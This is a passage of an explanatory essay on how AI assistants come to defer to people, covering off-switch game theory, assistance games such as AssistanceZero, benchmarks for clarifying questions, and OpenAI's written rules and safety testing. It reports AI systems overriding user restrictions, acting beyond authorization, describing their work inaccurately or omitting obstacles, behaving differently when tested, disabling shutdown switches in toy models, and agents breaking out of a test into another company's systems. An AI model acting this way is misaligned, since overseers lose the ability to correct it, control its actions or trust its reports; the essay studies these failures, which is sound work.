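Between these extremes, giving the person more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the AI goes from always asking to almost never asking when it is allowed to send one additional message.

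Nobody in these examples is worse off by the payoffs in the table, because the AI stops asking only when that raises the average payoff they share. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs may leave out something people care about, and then maximizing them can be a mistake. They also consider a person who doesn't think about why the AI asked. Giving her more information can lower the shared payoff, so the AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. They leave open how often situations like these arise in practice.

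### Listening and obeying

The off-switch theorem resembles the result that free information never hurts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions both that result and its similarity to the theorem. The free-information result assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a sophisticated AI would know that its own updating might go wrong. If it assigns any probability to updating incorrectly, it should refuse free information in some situations. This shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often.

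The expected-utility assumption matters more to the overall case for value uncertainty. Neth points out that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. But the robot in Lavaland needed worst-case planning to stay out of the lava, so a designer who wants both promises can't assume that the theorem still applies. In the ±10 gamble, a pure worst-case planner with a fallible supervisor would switch itself off because acting and waiting could both lose 10, which makes it safe but useless. A referee suggested that designers should avoid risk-sensitive AI, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want an AI that reflects this.

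Even an ideal Bayesian may not defer, because deferring requires it to obey a person's answer rather than learn from the answer and then decide for itself. Neth adapts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking and obeying is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking.

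With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, as long as it could overrule her, but her answer wouldn't change what it did. If she said no, Rob would be 84% sure that she didn't want the hotel. Rob would still book the hotel, because she would lose an average of only 5 points if her answer was true and gain 45 if it was misleading.

Better microphones could reduce mishearing, but Neth notes that people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A designer could try to make the AI ignore this possibility, but it would then have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at tasks that require a good one. The example depends on Alice having much more to gain than to lose. Where a bad action could be disastrous, the inequality derived from the work of Wängberg and colleagues favors deferring, and an AI that recognized the danger would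 keep deferring even if many more answers were misleading.

### Deference without uncertainty about values

Wängberg and colleagues list three other ways researchers try to obtain deference: making the AI indifferent to shutdown, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer to be shut down. Carey's examples show problems with two of these. An AI with a large reward for shutting down does so immediately and achieves nothing. An indifferent AI leaves its shutdown switch alone if disabling it has a downside, but disables it for even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

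Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and which would work even if the rest of the AI had serious errors. In his example, hard-coding the AI to obey shutdown orders lets the human earn 0.9 points on average, whereas without it none of her strategies could avoid a loss. But if the faulty AI can avoid receiving the order, it will. The AI therefore also needs a small incentive to keep the module, and Carey leaves the design of such a system to future work.

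*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes deference part of the reward. It adds a second policy to an AI whose behavior is already fixed. At each step, this policy decides whether to act or ask, and at the same time a human decides whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The human can substitute another action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and she chooses to oversee. In the main version, both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

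The test used a version of Lavaland where the original AI's route crossed lava that it had never seen in training. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and an unsafe action carried a penalty of 50. If oversight makes a step safe, it is therefore worth using when the risk of a violation exceeds 0.4%. The simulated human didn't know the way to the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. After training, the AI asked on about 28% of steps, reached the goal and never touched lava.

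A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to use tools such as email or a smart lock while following instructions that left out important details. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of AI and human. On new scenarios, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that training can teach selective deference, but no person took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

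They also prove that if the AI benefits from acting instead of asking at some step, the human can't be worse off. The proof requires a *potential game*, in which a single shared function captures whatever either player gains by changing only its own behavior. It also requires that the human not benefit from the questions apart from their effect on that shared function. When both players have the same reward, these conditions hold automatically and the theorem is almost trivial, since anything that raises the AI's reward raises the human's by the same amount.

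This approach doesn't require the AI to infer anyone's preferences, but someone still has to specify which actions are unsafe. The AI learns to ask because the reward penalizes those actions. If the specification omits a danger, training gives the AI no reason to ask about it, and the game doesn't let the human override the AI when it chooses to act.

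## Whether uncertainty survives into the deployed assistant

The AI in the Oversight Game learned to ask without having a probability distribution over what people want. An assistant trained against an ensemble of reward models is in a similar position, because the uncertainty is in the reward models, which developers don't usually release.

### What happens to the ensemble

During training, the reward models score each response the policy generates, and a rule such as UWO combines their scores into one number. The training algorithm then makes responses with high numbers more likely. After many rounds, the developer releases the policy without the reward models.

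The policy learns only from the combined score. In the earlier example, five reward models gave response B scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −4, which UWO combined into −2.72. Response A, which the models agreed about, got 2.0. With a KL weight of 1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the trained policy produces A about 99% of the time. A single reward model that scored A at 2.0 and B at −2.72 would have led to the same policy, so the policy's behavior on this prompt can't show whether the reward models disagreed about B or all scored it low.

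The difference matters when a user objects. Suppose an agent still had all five reward functions, considered them equally plausible, and saw the user choose B over A. Under the fifth function, that choice has a probability of about 0.2%, compared with about 88% under each of the others. Seeing it would reduce the fifth function's posterior probability from 20% to less than 0.1% and raise B's expected reward from 2.4 to about 4. The deployed policy can't do this calculation because it doesn't have the five functions. It may still switch to B, since a language model reads the whole conversation before it replies. But it learned how to respond to corrections in training, and the ensemble's disagreement about B doesn't affect that response.

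Asking questions works the same way. Suppose 60% of people want blunt feedback and 40% want gentle feedback, and a reply is worth 1 if it matches what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. A blunt reply is then worth 0.6 on average. If the reward model scores each reply separately and gives a clarifying question 0.3, the policy learns to guess. If the reward covers the whole conversation and subtracts 0.1 for the user's effort in answering a question, asking first and then giving the matching reply is worth 0.9, so the policy learns to ask.

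An uncertainty penalty could also lead the policy to ask questions. If the ensemble's members disagreed enough about blunt feedback for the penalty to subtract 0.4, guessing would score 0.2, less than asking. But this choice would be made once, during training, for a type of prompt, so the policy might keep asking users who had already said what they wanted unless training covered that case too.

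Best-of-n is an exception because the reward models stay in use after release. A developer could have the system ask the user whenever the reward models disagreed about the best response. The developer would have to build that step, and another to update the reward models' weights after the user answered.

### Many programs fit the same training

Rohin Shah, who used the example of a pie-baking robot to illustrate the benefits of assistance, thinks assistance games are a great framework. But he mostly doesn't work on them, because he doubts they offer a solution if developers reach human-level AI by scaling up deep learning.

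His reason is that deep learning is a search over programs. The developer specifies a loss function, and training finds a program (a setting of the network's weights) that does well on it. The intelligence is in this program, so assistance-style safety requires the program itself to maintain uncertainty about what people want and narrow it down by watching them. Developers don't know how to design a program that does this. They can only constrain what it does on the training inputs, and many programs do the same thing on those inputs, though only some of them reason as an assistance game prescribes.

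In the pie example, one such program could keep a probability for each filling and ask Alice because her answer would change what it bakes. Another could have only learned to ask about fillings whenever someone mentions pie. If Alice was always available in training and never wrote anything down, both would have performed perfectly. But if she later left a note saying "cherry", the first program would read it and start baking, while the second would ask her anyway. That would be a minor nuisance, but the programs could also differ in how they respond to an order to stop. One might treat the order as evidence that it has made a mistake, while another might have only learned to halt after certain phrases.

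Shah would be more enthusiastic if AI were heading towards explicit planning or search algorithms, because designers could then put the uncertainty in by hand. He also notes that trying to control which program the training finds raises problems that other alignment researchers already work on. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the off-switch theorem describes a trained network, even one trained in an assistance game, but it doesn't show that such a network would behave badly.

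### A building game with hidden goals

For years the objection was hard to test, because researchers could only solve tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible reward functions. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and five colleagues changed this in *AssistanceZero* with a game they built, based on Minecraft, in which a person and an AI assistant construct a house together but only the person can see the plan. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block.

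Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1. This gives the assistant a reason to wait when it is unsure. If there is a 40% chance that a position should hold stone, placing stone there earns $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points on average, so the assistant should leave it empty. If the person then lays a row of stone beside it and the chance rises to 90%, the average becomes 0.8. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging a foundation, with very little knowledge of the plan, but it needs a lot to add the final decorations.

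Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that is also common in RLHF. The assistant could easily build a house when it had the plan, but it gave the human no help without one. They think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it mainly learns from the reward to build almost nothing.

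Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates the two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. Tree search needs to know what each move will earn and what will happen next. In this game, both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. So the network has four outputs:

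- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

The search uses the third output to estimate rewards and the fourth to simulate the human. After each simulated human action, the network predicts the house again, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. The designers train the third output on the true plan, which they have because they chose it.

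The following results come from 1,000 games with houses that weren't in the training data, played with a simulated human:

| Assistant | Building actions by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 158 | 27.3% |

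The pair also completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated human alone. The best version of PPO relied partly on rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The last row of the table bears on Shah's objection. Without search, nothing in the system explicitly calculates what an action is worth under each possible plan. The network takes the game so far as input and picks a move, much as a language model picks a token, and it helps just as much as it does with search. It does need memory. In a separate comparison, a version without memory built −0.6% of the house, doing slightly more damage than good, while the full version built 25%. The trained network therefore carried information about the human's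 goal from one step to the next and used it.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can survive, in some form, into a trained network. But besides constraining the network's behavior, the designers trained it to predict the plan, which probably made it more likely to represent the plan internally. Its success on new houses from the same collection also doesn't show what it would do in a situation unlike any in its training.

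### Sixteen players and a simulated one

An assistant that learns by playing thousands of games needs a simulated human to play with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared several ways of imitating them. A model that copied the recordings was too slow, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. A model trained to maximize reward finished 99%. The best compromise, which used the copied behavior as a starting point for tree search, finished 75%. Assistants that had trained with simulations built only to maximize reward did worst when paired with other simulated humans. This agrees with the earlier finding that the wrong model of human error can lead an AI to wrong inferences.

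The researchers then tested the assistant on 16 real players. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an AI that imitated how a human assistant plays. The players rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
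| Expert human | 4.0 |

Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The imitating AI stood in for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that comes before RLHF in training a language model. The study had no full RLHF baseline, because raters would have struggled to judge single moves such as a step to the left. It therefore supports assistance games over imitation but does not settle how they compare with a reward model.

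The game is also much easier for the assistant than ordinary life would be. The designers drew every goal from a collection of houses, so the assistant's prior was close to correct, and they could check each prediction against the true plan, whereas nobody has a collection of true human values to train on. The player knew exactly what she wanted because she had a blueprint, and most mistakes affected only one block. The game also had no off switch, so it did not test whether the assistant would let itself be shut down. An assistant that removes extra blocks after a correction is accepting evidence about the plan, and a confident assistant could do that and still ignore an order to stop.

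### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to set up the same game for a language model. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would be written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the human, using a description the assistant couldn't see. Another would use the same description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some of which even the simulated human couldn't see. An assistant that fooled the human would still fail the hidden tests, so it would have a reason to look for bugs the human hadn't noticed.

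The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, because the reward would come at the end of the conversation. But the judge's verdict is again a single learned score, so the assistant can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

Several teams have since trained language models in roughly this way. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) comes close to the recipe. It uses a fixed copy of GPT-4o as the simulated user and gives only that copy the user's true intent. The model in training can ask up to three questions before it answers, and the method favors questions with higher information gain, meaning that their answers reduce the model's uncertainty more. *When and What to Ask* (2026) starts from complete questions, removes some information, and rewards the model for asking about what is missing. It also trains models to correct users who make misleading claims.

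*SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model to separate its private reasoning about its uncertainty from the questions it asks the user, and rewards both the timing and content of those questions. The paper reports more completed tasks and shorter conversations, which suggests that the model didn't simply learn to ask more questions.

Reward seems to matter more than examples in teaching a model to ask for missing information. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a version of Qwen 2.5 trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.65 on writing tasks with missing information, compared with 0.50 for the original model. Fine-tuning on example conversations lowered the original model's score to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. The examples contained good questions, but apparently didn't teach either model when to ask one.

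### Knowing when to ask

Coding agents, which edit and run software on a user's behalf, provide a harder test because they can do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents vague versions of tasks from a well-known set of software problems. Interacting with the user improved the agents' performance by up to 74%, but the agents struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones.

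*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, measures this directly. Its tasks contain *blockers*, such as missing or contradictory information, that an agent discovers only as it works. The score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker and the share of blockers that it asks about. Here is how three agents would score on a task with four blockers:

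| Questions asked | Blockers addressed | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.18 |

An agent can't do well by staying silent or by asking about everything. The benchmark's failure analysis found that some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed a gap in their knowledge. Others detected that they were highly uncertain but made the mistake anyway. A third group asked broad, imprecise questions and didn't correct themselves. The second group suggests that recognizing uncertainty and acting on it are separate skills in a trained network. This is a problem for the assistance-game argument, in which an uncertain agent that can ask will do so whenever the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

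Scale AI also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in domains it hadn't trained on. Scale AI concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer is evidence that the model didn't just learn a habit tied to one domain, such as always asking about file formats, but Shah's argument implies that many other programs could also have passed these tests.

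### Requirements that the user doesn't know about

A clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that turned out to be necessary. They judged that agents could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself.

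For example, suppose a shop's checkout keeps timing out and its owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that the first attempt usually went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The owner can't warn it because she hasn't seen the logs. This resembles Alice's omission of lava, except that the agent can find the missing information in the logs.

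Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. They gave some agents the full list and others only the user's partial instruction. They also varied the prompt. One version told the agent to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and another told it to treat the instruction as evidence. These are the shares of tasks on which three of the models met all five requirements:

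| Model | Partial instruction, taken literally | Partial instruction, taken as evidence | The same, after up to four attempts with feedback | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

Across eight frontier models, the success rate fell by 53 to 67 points without the full list. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points, which suggests that they can do some of this inference when asked. Adding a planning stage before the work didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with it, and often made them stop exploring too early.

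After the first attempt, most progress came from the user's complaints. When she reported a problem, the frontier models fixed it by the next attempt 37% to 59% of the time, but they fixed at most 18% of the remaining problems before she mentioned them. They often fixed the fault she described but missed the rule behind it. The AssistanceZero assistant had done better on its much simpler problem, removing a whole layer of blocks after a player broke one.

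Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of the 100, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had printed. The exact rates may not carry over to real projects, because a language model played the user and every task was guaranteed to contain the evidence. But the failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that current agents already keep a good posterior over what their users want.

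### Deference by written principle

Developers of commercial assistants mostly take a more direct approach. They write down when the model should obey, ask or stop, and train it to behave that way, for instance by having a grader score its behavior against the text. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The latest revision, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, has five core values, the first of which is "Be faithful to human intent". The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, consider other evidence of what the person wants, and check with her if she might not endorse her request on reflection. That last rule concerns the fourth kind of uncertainty in the rice example, which ensembles and assistance games both have trouble representing.

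The rules for a particular model can be detailed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to developers who use its newest model. When the user's intent is unclear, the model may propose a next step and wait. For longer jobs, the guide suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. It should stop to ask if the scope changes a lot, if it is stuck, or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also give it a tool for asking a question while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer. Shah's robot similarly makes the crust before Alice has chosen a filling, but it does so because of an expected value calculation, while the model follows instructions written by a person.

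In the off-switch game, the incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, so it shrinks as confidence grows. A written rule, such as one to check before deleting files, has the advantage of applying however confident the model is. But it works only as well as training instilled it. If the model has learned the rule imperfectly, or doesn't recognize that it covers a situation, the model has no second reason to wait.

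### How well the rules hold

OpenAI tests whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions, hide obstacles from users or break the principles in the Model Spec, according to its *How we measure alignment*. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and respecting warnings.

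Earlier results were mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reports that the model scored about 94% on a test of general confirmations and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. If 94% is the chance that the model asks when it should, and each case is independent, it has only a 29% chance of asking every time in a job with 20 such cases. The higher score for money and messages is encouraging, but the developers had anticipated those dangers. In *GPT-5.6*, his review of the next model's report, Mowshowitz concluded that the largest version, Sol, was too willing to override users' restrictions.

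On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had been planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the new model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

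Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model would sometimes turn to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe, but that it had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said that it is difficult to balance the two. Someone who gives an agent a long job wants it to work around a broken link but not a missing permission, though both can keep it from finishing. Neither account gives a failure rate, and OpenAI still had to investigate the cause, so the episode can't establish that training for persistence weakened the model's deference. It does show that deference can get worse from one version to the next while the model becomes more capable. The tests caught the problem before the public release.

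Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to the company's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Such omissions weaken human control even if the model obeys every order, because people can't correct problems they don't know about. The software installer in Lang and colleagues' example caused the same difficulty by suppressing its error messages.

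The tests are limited because a model may notice that it is being tested and change its behavior to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants. OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often do this respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores are still useful for comparing models, even if they are a poor guide to the actual rate of violations.

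OpenAI supplements deference with controls outside the model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2's release, explains that because the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", it trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings where they are used. OpenAI tightened these controls after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Carey similarly preferred a simple shutdown module because a barrier outside the model can work whatever the model has learned about what people want.
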